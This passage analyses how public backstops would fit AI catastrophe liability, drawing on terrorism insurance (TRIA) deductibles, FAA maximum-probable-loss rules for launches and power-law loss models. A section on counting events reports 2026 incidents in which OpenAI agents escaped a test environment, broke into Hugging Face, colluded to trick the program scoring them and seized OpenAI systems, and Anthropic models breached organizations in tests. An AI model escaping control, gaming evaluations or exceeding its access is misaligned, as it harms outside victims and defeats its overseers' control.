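A percentage deductible gives the state no fixed attachment point. Premiums in the covered lines came to $314.1 billion in 2024, so all insurers' deductibles together total about $62.8 billion. If an attack hit every insurer in proportion to its size, the Treasury would pay nothing until the loss passed that amount. If the loss fell on fewer insurers, the Treasury would start paying at a much lower total. The next table divides a $40 billion loss, assuming that the affected insurers share it in proportion to their premiums.

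| Share of the market affected | Combined deductibles ($ billion) | Insurers pay ($ billion) | Treasury pays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.8 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 31.4 | 33.1 | 6.9 |
| 25% | 15.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 13.0 | 27.0 |

Commercial policyholders would repay most of this federal money. After an attack, the Treasury must add a surcharge to commercial insurance policies until it has collected 140 percent of the difference between the aggregate retention amount, an industry-wide figure, and the losses insurers have paid without reimbursement. For 2025, the aggregate retention amount was the smaller of about $53.3 billion and the total insured loss.

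In the 25 percent row, insurers pay $20.6 billion of the $40 billion, and the $19.4 billion difference is everything the Treasury paid. The surcharges would have to raise $27.2 billion, or about 8.7 percent of one year's covered premiums. For the large insurer with the $5 billion loss, they would raise $3.4 billion, or about 1.1 percent.

For losses below $53.3 billion, then, the Treasury eventually gets back more than it paid. The government's lasting exposure starts above that level, which is more than three times the $16.3 billion of formal cover for a reactor accident. For these larger losses, the Treasury secretary may choose to recover the remaining federal money through a surcharge of up to 3 percent of premiums.

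The surcharge falls on commercial policyholders generally, though its rate can vary by region and type of insurance. If an insurer wrote too many policies on one city block, it pays its deductible and its 20 percent share, but customers of insurers that avoided the block also help repay the Treasury. The nuclear pool has the same weakness, since other firms help pay for one firm's risky choices.

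The federal government might also not collect the surcharge. Businesses would owe it in the years after an attack, when many could be struggling, and Congress could waive it. Current law requires the Treasury to finish mandatory collection by 2029, so after an attack late in 2027 it would have about two years to raise the $27.2 billion, which would take a surcharge of more than 4 percent of premiums a year.

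### From 7 percent to 20 percent

In 2003 the deductible was 7 percent of premiums. With that deductible and today's other rules, the large insurer would have paid $1.56 billion of its $5 billion loss instead of $2.6 billion, and the small insurer would have paid $29.6 million instead of $40 million.

The deductible had reached 20 percent by 2014 and has stayed there, but Congress has since increased the private share in other ways. The 2015 renewal gradually raised the trigger from $100 million to $200 million and cut the federal share from 85 to 80 percent. It also raised the aggregate retention amount from $27.5 billion to $37.5 billion, then tied it to insurers' combined deductibles. By 2025 the retention amount had risen another 42 percent without a vote in Congress. The nuclear primary layer does not grow automatically.

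*Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement to Congress by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, summarises the agency's work on how these changes affected insurers. Insurers told GAO that they had reconsidered their risks at each renewal and adjusted. A broker and a trade association said insurers could adjust because the changes were gradual and expected. The Treasury reported in 2018 and 2024 that terrorism cover was available and affordable. Estimates of the share of businesses that buy it range from about 60 to nearly 80 percent.

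The market therefore survived a near-tripling of the deductible, but there is little evidence of how much the increase itself cost. The data are weakest for the years when the deductible was rising, because state regulators did not require detailed reports on terrorism cover before 2015 and federal data collection began after the deductible had stopped rising.

Insurers' ability to pay is also unproven. The Treasury estimates that they received $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2023. An attack that hit the whole industry could cost them $62.8 billion in deductibles in one year, nearly as much as those two decades of premiums, though insurers also hold other capital.

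In a survey for GAO's 2014 report, most insurers said that a higher deductible or a larger private share above it could affect how much cover they sold and what they charged. They also expected rating agencies to question companies whose risk was too concentrated, which would lead the industry to cut back. The insurers had an interest in low deductibles and were predicting their own behaviour. Still, their prediction is plausible, because an insurer can reduce its exposure to a city much more easily than it can raise capital.

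Increases in the trigger have mattered most to small insurers. Dividing the trigger by the deductible percentage gives the premium level below which an insurer's losses can exceed its deductible without reaching the trigger. That level was about $71 million in 2003, when the trigger was $5 million. It was $500 million by 2014 and is now $1 billion. People in the industry told GAO that small insurers and those selling workers' compensation were the most affected, and that some might leave the market.

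In a GAO model, the terrorism insurance deductible had to rise substantially to reduce the Treasury's losses by much. GAO modelled a $50 billion loss, similar to that of September 11, shared equally by the ten largest insurers under the 2014 rules. After mandatory recoupment, the federal government would have been left with $23 billion of the loss. Raising the aggregate retention amount from $27.5 billion to $35 billion would have cut that to $15 billion. A similar saving from the deductible would have required raising it from 20 percent to more than 35 percent. Raising the private share above the deductible had no visible effect on the federal loss.

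The Treasury later recovers money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. Leaving aside the extra 40 percent, its final cost is the total loss minus the larger of the aggregate retention amount and what insurers have paid themselves. While insurers have paid less than the aggregate retention amount, each extra dollar they pay up front reduces the later surcharge by a dollar and leaves the Treasury's final cost unchanged. Over that range, the deductible determines how much of the cost falls on the insurers that sold the affected policies rather than on commercial policyholders in general. That affects insurers' incentives even where it saves taxpayers nothing.

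### The 2026 reauthorization

Congress designed the program to last three years and has extended it four times. It lapsed once, for 12 days around the start of 2015. The current extension ends in December 2027, but insurers have pressed for early renewal because they are already negotiating policies that run past that date.

The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *RER, CIAT Urge Senate to Advance Long-Term TRIA Reauthorization*. The bill would extend the program through 2034 and, from 2029, raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million. The statute now sets no deadlines for the Treasury, but the bill would require the secretary to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide within another 90, with a possible extension to one year after the damage.

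The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on September 28, 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the program for seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). At the end of September, the two chambers still had to agree on one text before the extension could become law, and the industry hoped for the president's signature by the end of the year. The Roundtable, whose coalition of property owners and insurers wants the program renewed, says that both bills keep the program's existing structure, which includes the 20 percent deductible.

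None of the amendments the House committee voted on would have changed the deductible. The closest was a proposal from John Rose, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the federal share to 70 percent, raise the trigger to $250 million, shorten the extension to five years and study an annual fee for insurers. It lost 49 to 2. In the opinion article *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann, an actuarial analyst, takes the vote as a sign that the House does not currently see limiting taxpayers' exposure as a priority.

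Under Rose's terms, the large insurer would have paid $2.9 billion of its $5 billion loss instead of $2.6 billion. With a 25 percent deductible and the federal share still at 80 percent, it would have paid $3 billion. For a loss this size, Rose's change would have saved the Treasury nothing in the end, because the surcharge already recovers the whole federal payment. The higher trigger would have exposed insurers with premiums of up to $1.25 billion to the cliff.

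The main argument for moving more of the risk to insurers is that Congress meant the program to last only until they could cover terrorism themselves. The Congressional Research Service says that insurers have greatly expanded their financial capacity since then. They also pay nothing in advance for the federal guarantee, which gives them little reason to look for private alternatives.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, defended the current terms in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2026). It argued that the private share already grows in proportion to premiums and that even seemingly minor changes could disrupt the market. The Roundtable's coalition says the existing structure keeps insurers of all sizes in business. Both represent companies that benefit from the guarantee. The Congressional Research Service, which does not represent those companies, also warns that the program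 could end up sharing very little risk if the private share keeps rising.

The numbers support that warning. The $100 billion cap is fixed, while the deductibles grow with premiums. At a deductible of about 32 percent, insurers' combined deductibles would already reach the cap, so an attack whose losses were spread evenly across the industry would never bring in federal money. At 20 percent, the same would happen once covered premiums reached $500 billion. If premiums grew by 6 percent a year from 2024, they would reach that level in 2032, before the proposed extension ended. Raising the deductible would bring that date forward.

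The argument about cost to taxpayers is weaker than it sounds. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the House bill would increase both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, probably because the Treasury collects 140 percent of what it must recover. The estimate is an average over possible outcomes, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an extreme attack. It also counts surcharges as a gain to the government, although businesses pay them.

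### What does not carry over to AI

Most AI disasters would not qualify under the current TRIA. GAO found that cyberattacks would often fail certification because they may not be violent or dangerous, may aim at money instead of coercion, or may cause their damage abroad. An accident involving an AI system would usually fail because nobody intended to coerce anyone. An AI statute would therefore need its own definition of a covered event. GAO suggests that any federal cyber program should collect a fee or recover its costs afterwards, and should make assistance depend on meeting security requirements.

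The act also reimburses insurers only for what they have paid under their policies. The largest terrorist losses would probably come from nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological attacks, and many private policies may in effect exclude those. The act would then reimburse little of the largest losses. Insurers are now asking to exclude AI claims from general policies, so an AI backstop modeled on TRIA would have to specify which kinds of harm they must cover.

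Basing the deductible on premiums works poorly in a new market. Suppose an insurer sold a developer $500 million of AI catastrophe cover for $50 million, or 10 percent of the limit, the top of the range that Trout expects. If Congress applied the 20 percent rule to that premium alone, the deductible would be only $10 million, and a loss that used up the whole policy would cost the insurer $108 million and the Treasury $392 million. If Congress instead counted all of the insurer's commercial premiums and these came to $10 billion, the deductible would be $2 billion and the insurer would pay the entire $500 million. The state's attachment point would be 200 times as high in the second case.

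In both versions the developer pays only its premium. TRIA contains no retention for whoever caused the harm, because terrorists are not available to pay for the losses they cause and the insured businesses can do little to prevent those losses. AI developers, by contrast, can do a great deal to prevent a disaster, but an insurer's deductible gives them a reason to do so only if the insurer charges careless developers more or refuses to cover them.

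If lawmakers applied the percentage directly to developers, the deductible would lose the link between firm size and potential claims that makes it reasonable for insurers. An insurer that doubles the number of buildings it covers roughly doubles both its premiums and the claims it could face, though the measure is crude even for insurers. A company that insures farm buildings in Nebraska has the same deductible as one that insures office towers in Manhattan if their premiums are equal. A developer's revenue measures what customers pay for its models, and a free model could cause as much damage as an expensive one.

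## Setting the layer from a modelled loss: maximum probable loss in space launch

Premiums and revenue are only stand-ins for the damage a company might do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private rocket launches in the United States, tries to estimate the damage directly. For each licence it calculates a maximum probable loss (MPL), the largest loss whose probability is still above a set threshold. The launch company must insure itself for that amount or show that it has the money.

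Congress set up this scheme in 1988, partly because the government was already liable for some launch damage. Under two treaties from 1967 and 1972, a country that launches a space object is liable for damage the object does to other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

### From simulated accidents to an insurance requirement

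In a report to Congress, the FAA says its software simulates thousands of accidents for a planned flight, covering every moment at which the rocket could fail and each way it could behave afterwards. Each simulated accident has a probability and a set of falling fragments. The software calculates where each fragment lands and whether it hits a person or a building, then counts the deaths and serious injuries.

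For each number of casualties, the FAA adds up the probabilities of all the accidents that would hurt at least that many people. These totals form a falling curve called the risk profile. The area under the curve equals the average number of casualties per launch, but the average alone is not enough to set an insurance requirement, because a flight with a tiny chance of hurting 100 people can have the same average as one with a larger chance of hurting a single person.

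The FAA needs a probability cut-off to turn the curve into an amount. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the text of the rules in force in August 2026, counts a loss to third parties as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. The cut-off is one in 100,000 for government property and staff involved in the launch, because the government accepts more risk than bystanders do. The FAA counts each casualty as a $3 million loss.

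The curve in this table is invented, but the method is the FAA's.

| Casualties, at least | Probability per launch | Cost at $3 million each | With 25% added for property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million | $3.75 million |
| 12 | 1 in 1 million | $36 million | $45 million |
| 33 | 1 in 10 million | $99 million | $124 million |
| 60 | 1 in 100 million | $180 million | $225 million |

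At the current cut-off the company would have to cover 33 casualties, or $99 million before property damage, compared with 12 casualties, or $36 million, at one in a million. The 25 percent for property is a rule of thumb that GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) describes; it used to be 50 percent. The FAA can also draw a separate curve for damage to typical homes and commercial buildings. The maximum probable loss "is NOT the maximum possible loss," as the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns, so nobody has to insure against 60 casualties, even though the model gives them some chance of happening.

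However large the modelled loss, the coverage required for third-party claims cannot exceed $500 million or the most available on the world market at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower. Market supply only limits the required amount here, whereas it sets the amount under the nuclear rule.

A company can put money in escrow or set aside reserves instead of buying insurance. If it buys a policy, the policy must pay from the first dollar unless the company sets aside money to cover the deductible. The company's own retention is therefore normally zero, even though the FAA sizes the first-loss layer by the damage an accident could do.

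### The federal layer and its upper limit

The federal government pays third-party claims above the required cover, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Inflation had raised that limit to about $2.7 billion by 2012, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), and to $3.1 billion by 2017. The launch company, or whoever else is legally liable, pays any claims beyond that. In a $5 billion accident under the 2017 limit, the insurers of a company with $99 million of cover would pay $99 million, the government would pay $3.1 billion, and the company would owe the remaining $1.8 billion.

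If the company cannot pay the losses above the public layer, victims go uncompensated for them. A frontier developer with over $100 billion in cash could pay, and for such a developer the upper limit would change incentives. Suppose an AI developer has a $10 billion retention, the state pays the next $40 billion, and the disaster costs $100 billion. The developer owes $60 billion, made up of its retention and the $50 billion above the public layer. In the exponential model of safety spending used earlier, it would spend $248 million a year on safety, compared with $69 million if the state paid everything above the retention. The limit would also protect taxpayers, provided the government really left the developer to pay the losses above it.

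The federal promise depends on Congress appropriating the money. Once a court finds that liability may exceed the required cover, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. In 2012 GAO reported that China, France and Russia put no limit on what the state would pay for a launch accident. No claim anywhere had exceeded a private launch company's insurance, so none of these promises had been tested.

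Like the terrorism program, the launch indemnity is temporary, and Congress has extended it many times. It was due to lapse at the end of September 2025. In December 2024 SpaceNews reported that the final text of the annual defence bill would extend it to September 2028, and the extension became law. PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, which reproduces the statute, gives September 30, 2028 as the deadline for complete licence applications.

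### A new model with the old cut-off

Until 2015 the FAA used a much simpler calculation, the overlay method. It estimated the area that debris would cover if the rocket broke up, multiplied it by the population density, and applied a factor of 1.5 for fires and collapsing buildings. The results were high enough to protect the government but did not closely match the actual risks of a launch. The method also worked badly for small rockets in remote areas. Research on a replacement began in 2003. The FAA dates the switch to April 2015, though GAO puts it a year later.

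The FAA's change of model could have moved the boundary between private and public money. If a more accurate model gives lower losses, companies buy less insurance and the government's layer starts lower, even though nobody has decided that the public should take more risk. Congress had asked the FAA to check this balance, but GAO found that, for lack of resources, the agency had not reconsidered its cut-offs after changing the model.

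Requirements averaged about $99 million per launch in 2012. Five licences that the FAA reported for 2016 averaged $51 million, but these may have been for safer flights, so the lower average does not establish that requirements fell generally. In 2024 an industry committee described requirements as often around $100 million. The five 2016 requirements ranged from $10 million to $99 million, so a fixed requirement of $51 million would have been about five times what the least dangerous flight needed and about half of what the most dangerous one needed.

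The FAA's value of $3 million per casualty also dates from the 1980s, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. A study that the agency commissioned in 2015 suggested roughly doubling it. The federal layer, which Congress tied to inflation, had doubled by 2016. The company's share has therefore shrunk relative to the government's, much as the insured nuclear layer has shrunk relative to the reactor owners' pool. At $6 million per casualty, the requirement in the invented example would be $198 million before property damage. In 2012 insurers were willing to cover up to $500 million per launch, so enough cover would have been available.

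### The proposal to move the cut-off

In March 2024 an industry committee that the FAA had convened proposed raising the cut-off for third parties from one in ten million to one in a million. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) argues that the existing figure never had an actuarial basis. It quotes the FAA's 1996 explanation that the chance of any third-party casualty at federal launch sites was about one in a million, so a cut-off at that level would have given a maximum probable loss of zero. The agency did not think Congress wanted launch companies to buy no insurance, so it chose a cut-off ten times lower.

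The FAA thus chose a probability that would produce the result it wanted. That doesn't make the choice unreasonable, since no formula can determine how much risk the public should accept. But the rule is less objective than its simulations make it seem, and a legislature that copied it for AI would have to make a similar choice.

The committee gave several other reasons for the change:

- With the new model, the FAA no longer expects a one-in-a-million cut-off to produce negligible requirements.
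- The FAA already uses one in a million as its safety limit for the risk to any individual, so the two rules would match.
- About 1,000 American launches since 1986 have caused no bodily injury to uninvolved third parties.
- Insurance costs weigh most on companies with small rockets.

The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1,000 launches without an injury are statistically compatible with a chance of injury as high as 0.3 percent per launch, which is 3,000 times one in a million. The committee concedes that the number of launches is small given the probabilities under discussion.

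Matching the cut-off to the individual safety limit also confuses the risk to any one person with the risk of a large loss. Suppose 33 people are standing together, and there is a one-in-two-million chance that a single fragment hits them all. The risk to each person is within the individual limit. With a cut-off of one in a million, the company would not have to insure against that accident, but with a cut-off of one in ten million it would need $99 million of cover.

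A better argument for the change is that it would cost taxpayers very little if the model is roughly right. In the invented example, the government would take over losses between $36 million and $99 million. Losses would reach that range less than once in a million launches, so the government's expected cost would be at most $63 per launch. GAO found that launch companies paid about 1 percent of the amount of cover they bought. At that rate, dropping $63 million of cover would save them $630,000 per launch. The real saving is probably smaller, because the top of a policy usually costs less per dollar of cover than the bottom. Even if the model understated the risk a thousandfold, the public's expected cost would be no more than $63,000 per launch.

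By the same arithmetic, the average casualty cost of a launch is about $170, if the curve in the table falls smoothly between its points. Insurance for $99 million would cost nearly $1 million. Part of that price covers small property claims, the insurers' capital and their doubts about the model, but expected losses still can't explain a requirement of this size. Its main use is to have money ready for victims and to spare the Treasury from paying in all but the rarest accidents.

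How rarely the Treasury would pay depends on the number of launches. Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026) counts 217 American commercial launches in 2025 and reports that the government expects as many as 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If every requirement sat exactly at its cut-off, the chance that public money was needed in a given year would be:

| Launches a year | Cut-off of 1 in 10 million | Cut-off of 1 in 1 million |
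|---|---|---|
| 217 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

A lawmaker who wants to limit the public's annual risk should therefore tighten the cut-off as activity grows, but the FAA's rule keeps it constant for each launch.

Twenty-six of the 29 voting members approved the report as written, and none opposed it. The members came from launch companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin, and from insurers, brokers, spaceports and universities. Launch companies would save money under the proposal, but the insurers and brokers, who would probably sell less cover, voted for it too. The FAA has not adopted the proposal. Under its latest timetable, it needed until April 2026 to coordinate a response, and GAO still lists the re-examination of the cut-offs as unfinished.

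The committee also complained that it could not check the FAA's numbers. It asked for the contractor's reports on the main software, but the agency refused to provide them. The committee wants the FAA to publish its method, show each company what drives its requirement and pay for an independent review. If companies could run the model themselves, they could also see how a different launch site or flight path would lower their requirement. A modelled requirement can reward such choices, unlike the flat layer for large nuclear reactors.

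### The power-law test for AI

Applying this method to a frontier developer requires a curve for AI losses. No one has one, but a simple assumed curve shows how the method would behave. Suppose the chance that a developer causes a loss above $1 billion in a given year is 1 percent, and that larger losses follow a power law, a pattern that often fits the sizes of rare disasters. The chance of a loss greater than x billion dollars is then

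P(L > x) = 1% × x^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly the probability falls. If a is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times less likely. If a is 0.7, it is only five times less likely. Solving for the loss at a yearly cut-off q gives

x = (1% / q)^(1/a)

| Yearly cut-off | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 billion | $10 billion | $27 billion |
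| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $720 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $316 billion | $100 trillion | $13,900 trillion |

The FAA's cut-off does not give a usable loss here. With an exponent of 1, the loss is about as large as the world's yearly output, and with 0.7 it is more than a hundred times larger, which is impossible. The power law must stop holding at some smaller loss, but nobody knows where. At a cut-off of one in 10,000, lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.7 raises the layer from $100 billion, which Anthropic could perhaps pay, to $720 billion, which it could not.

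Telling those two exponents apart would take a very long time. The usual estimate of a power-law exponent a has an error of roughly a/√n after n losses, so a regulator would need between 20 and 45 losses above $1 billion to separate 0.7 from 1 with reasonable confidence. A single developer with a 1 percent chance of such a loss each year would take 2,000 to 4,500 years to cause that many. Smaller losses would accumulate much sooner, and the incident database that CSIS wants could collect them. But a regulator would then have to assume that a $10 million loss and a $100 billion loss follow the same power law, and a billing error that affects many customers is weak evidence about the risk of a biological attack.

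Even a correct cut-off would control only how often the state pays, not how much. If no loss can exceed $10 trillion and the state pays everything above the one-in-10,000 loss, then with an exponent of 1 the public layer starts at $100 billion and costs an average of $46 million a year. With an exponent of 0.7, the layer starts at $720 billion but costs an average of $288 million a year, about six times as much, although the state pays just as rarely. A legislature that wanted to limit the cost to taxpayers would need to cap the public layer as well as set a cut-off, as the launch scheme does.

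Every amount in the table is above the FAA's $500 million ceiling, so a rule copied unchanged from space launch would set the layer at $500 million at most. The FAA's other ceiling, the market-supply limit, could lower it to the amount the nuclear rule would set. The modelled loss matters for AI only if lawmakers drop both ceilings and let developers cover the layer with their own money.

The industry committee's other proposals show how far companies may push in the opposite direction. It wants the FAA to treat an insurance price as unreasonable if paying it would stop a company from competing in the global launch market. AI developers could easily make the same argument about foreign rivals. For rockets carrying nuclear material, which space insurers exclude, the committee wants the government to pay for nuclear damage from the first dollar. If an AI statute adopted the same rule, developers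 would bear no first-loss layer for any catastrophe that insurers refused to cover.

### Who would supply the probabilities

The FAA can model accidents that have never happened because it knows most of the inputs. Rockets have often failed, the FAA can calculate where the fragments would fall, and census data show where people live. A model of AI catastrophe losses would have to multiply much less certain estimates, such as the chance that someone tries to use a system for an attack, that its safeguards fail, that the attack works and that the damage reaches a given size. If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, their product could typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. With an exponent of 1, the $100 billion layer could then be anywhere from $11 billion to $900 billion.

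In the launch scheme, the company supplies the data and the FAA calculates the maximum probable loss. The company is responsible for the accuracy of its data and must report any changes promptly. This division of work suits AI too, but the regulator would need staff who could challenge the developer's figures, and might have to publish more of its reasoning than the FAA does.

A hard cut-off would make those disputes fiercer. Suppose a developer's worst plausible disaster would cost $50 billion and its next worst $2 billion. If the regulator puts the chance of the $50 billion disaster at one in 9,000 a year, a one-in-10,000 cut-off requires a $50 billion layer. If the developer persuades the regulator that the chance is one in 11,000, the layer falls to $2 billion. No one could tell those two probabilities apart, yet choosing between them would change the layer by $48 billion. Averaging the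 losses over a range of cut-offs would make the drop less abrupt.

Experts could fill some of the gaps, and Trout's survey method is one way to collect honest answers. The regulator would also have to decide how to combine them. If three experts put the yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the median is 0.1 percent. The average is 0.37 percent, because the highest estimate dominates it. With an exponent of 1, the one-in-10,000 loss is $1 trillion using the median, $3.7 trillion using the average and $100 billion using only the lowest estimate.

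Expert estimates are more useful for less rare losses. Forecasters can give yearly probabilities for AI losses above $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and within a decade a regulator could see whose forecasts for the smaller amounts had been accurate. That record would give some support to a cut-off of one in 100 or perhaps one in 1,000, but hardly any to one in 10,000. The curve's assumptions also matter less at these higher probabilities. At one in 1,000 the table gives $3 billion to $27 billion, a ninefold range, compared with a 72-fold range at one in 10,000.

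A developer would have to retain most of a layer in that range, and Anthropic's cash in June was almost five times the top of the range. But the range depends on the assumed 1 percent chance of a loss above $1 billion. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the one-in-1,000 loss would be $1 billion whatever the exponent.

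## What counts as one loss: events, years and shared responsibility

The FAA's cut-off applies to one launch, while the curve assumed for AI gives the chance of a loss in one year. How much a developer could owe under a $5 billion retention depends on whether the law applies it once per disaster, once per year or once ever.

Suppose a developer's models cause four disasters in a year, each costing $3 billion. The developer has no insurance and a retention of $5 billion, and the state pays the rest. If the law counts the disasters separately, each is smaller than the retention and the developer pays all $12 billion. If the law adds up the year's losses, the developer pays $5 billion and the state pays $7 billion.

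| The retention applies | Four $3 billion losses in one year | One $12 billion loss | Four $3 billion losses in each of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per event | 12 | 5 | 24 |
| Per year | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Once ever | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the annual rule, the developer pays $3 billion for the first disaster, $2 billion for the second and nothing for the other two or any later ones that year. The per-event rule keeps the developer liable for each new disaster but doesn't limit its total for the year. A law could combine the two, for example with a retention of $5 billion per event and a cap of $15 billion per year. The developer would then still pay $12 billion for four $3 billion losses, but for eight it would pay $15 billion instead of $24 billion.

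### A site, a year or a launch

The private insurance on a nuclear site has a single limit for the life of the policy, which ANI's *Insurance* puts at $500 million. Under the model policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), every payment reduces the limit, including what the insurers spend on lawyers and investigators, and the policy ends when nothing is left. If one site had two $300 million accidents, the policy would pay $300 million for the first and $200 million for the second. A lifetime retention would protect the developer in the same way that a lifetime limit protects the insurer, because after one large disaster the state would pay for all the later ones from the first dollar.

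An AI law would also have to specify whether legal costs count towards the retention. If they do, a developer with a $5 billion retention that spends $500 million fighting claims would pay victims only $4.5 billion before public money starts.

The reactor owners' pool, by contrast, counts each accident separately. Two accidents that each triggered the maximum charge would cost owners $316 million per reactor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, the yearly limit on owners' payments also applies per accident.

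The terrorism program adds up each insurer's losses over a calendar year. If an AI law did the same, two $3 billion losses in December would cost the developer $5 billion, but one in December and one in January would cost it $6 billion. Adding up losses over any twelve consecutive months would remove that difference.

Launch insurance covers one launch. For an orbital flight, the rules in the eCFR keep it in force until 30 days after the rocket releases its payload or 30 days after ignition, whichever is later. The closest equivalent for AI would be a separate retention for each model release, but a model can stay in use for years and could cause harm at any time. Launch cover also has to begin with the preparations at the launch site, as Ground Based Space Matters' *Space Insurance* explains. An AI retention that began only at public release would miss the most serious incident of 2026,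 because the main model involved was never meant for release.

### Counting the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technical report that OpenAI published in August also describes related behaviour before and after the attack:

| Dates (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI classifies it |
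|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Used leaked login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face | No evidence of a connection |
| June 26–July 4 | Took over an internal server for software packages, which then failed | An earlier event |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet, used accounts on other services and broke into Hugging Face | The incident |
| July 19 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Not part of the attack |

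OpenAI classifies the attack as one incident lasting less than a week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review by two staff members of the research group METR and one from Redwood Research, also treats it as a single "multi-day hack". Counting by victim gives at least three events, because the agents also used a customer's account at an unnamed storage service and broke into an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal. Counting by test run would give even more, since agents in several separate runs took part.

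The four rows are also less separate than they look. When OpenAI trained the agents that set up the July message board, earlier agents were already using one. On July 19, agents based on another model regained control of the package server with key material that the earlier activity had left behind. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the reviewers' view that the attack "grew out of these workstreams", meaning the agents' efforts to trick the program that scored their answers. However, the July agents got out through a different software flaw from the one used in June.

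Suppose each row had cost outsiders $3 billion. With a $5 billion retention per event, OpenAI would owe $12 billion if its own classification stood, and $5 billion if a court found one continuous event. OpenAI had no retention to consider when it wrote its report. If a retention applied, a developer would have a strong reason to describe everything as one continuous event.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to decide where one event ends and another begins, with access to records from outside the period the developer selects. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13. The web version of the review by Wijk and colleagues gives its scope as June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes May or July 19. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports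 that OpenAI later said incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular were separate.

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organizations during tests. These would be three events if counted by victim, but one if counted by cause and a single mistake in the test setup led to all three. If each breach had caused $3 billion in losses, the developer would owe $9 billion for three events or $5 billion for one.

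Counting by cause seems the better starting point, since the developer can fix a cause but can't choose how many people are harmed. But this needs a limit, because almost any two failures at one company share some cause. The law could count further damage as a new event once the developer has learned of a failure and had time to stop it. In the earlier example, where damage grows by $5 billion a day, another day's delay would then cost the developer another $5 billion, even after it had used up its first retention.

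Under this rule, the June and July events at OpenAI would probably count as separate losses. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI made fixes, resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. It is hard to decide what counts as learning. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a developer would gain by keeping them uninformed, so a monitoring alert should count as learning.

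### Definitions already in AI bills and laws

Some AI laws already define a catastrophe. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress uses almost the same figures to limit when the government could block a model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, relaying Politico, reports that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, and that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

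Neither text was written to decide who pays for a disaster, and a backstop that borrowed the definition would produce some odd results. Suppose attackers use one model against ten hospital networks and cause $300 million of damage to each. The $3 billion total is well over the threshold if the attack counts as one incident, but if it counts as ten, no loss reaches the threshold and the whole attack could fall outside the scheme, along with any strict liability or collateral requirements that came with it. A developer would then want to split losses when that keeps them below the threshold and merge them when that means paying fewer retentions. Using the same definition of an incident for the threshold and the retention would prevent this.

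Disasters with much smaller losses can also qualify for the backstop because of the number of people harmed. At the FAA's $3 million per casualty, a qualifying disaster with 50 casualties would cost $150 million. That is far below a $5 billion retention, so the state would pay nothing.

Nuclear law uses a much lower threshold. An accident counts as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence if it releases a substantial amount of radiation and either kills or hospitalises five people off-site or causes $5 million of damage there. The label makes it easier for victims to claim, because it stops the reactor owner from using defences such as the absence of negligence, but it does not release public money. Making claims easier may be a better use for a casualty threshold than deciding when the state pays.

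### Copies, modified models and two developers

When a developer runs thousands of copies of a model, one defect can appear in all of them, and a rule based on cause treats the resulting damage as one event. When other people control the copies, there is also the question of who bears the retention. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a company with $50 million of assets removes the safeguards by further training and causes $8 billion of damage. Private parties pay at most $50 million if the retention falls on that company, but $5 billion if it falls on the original developer.

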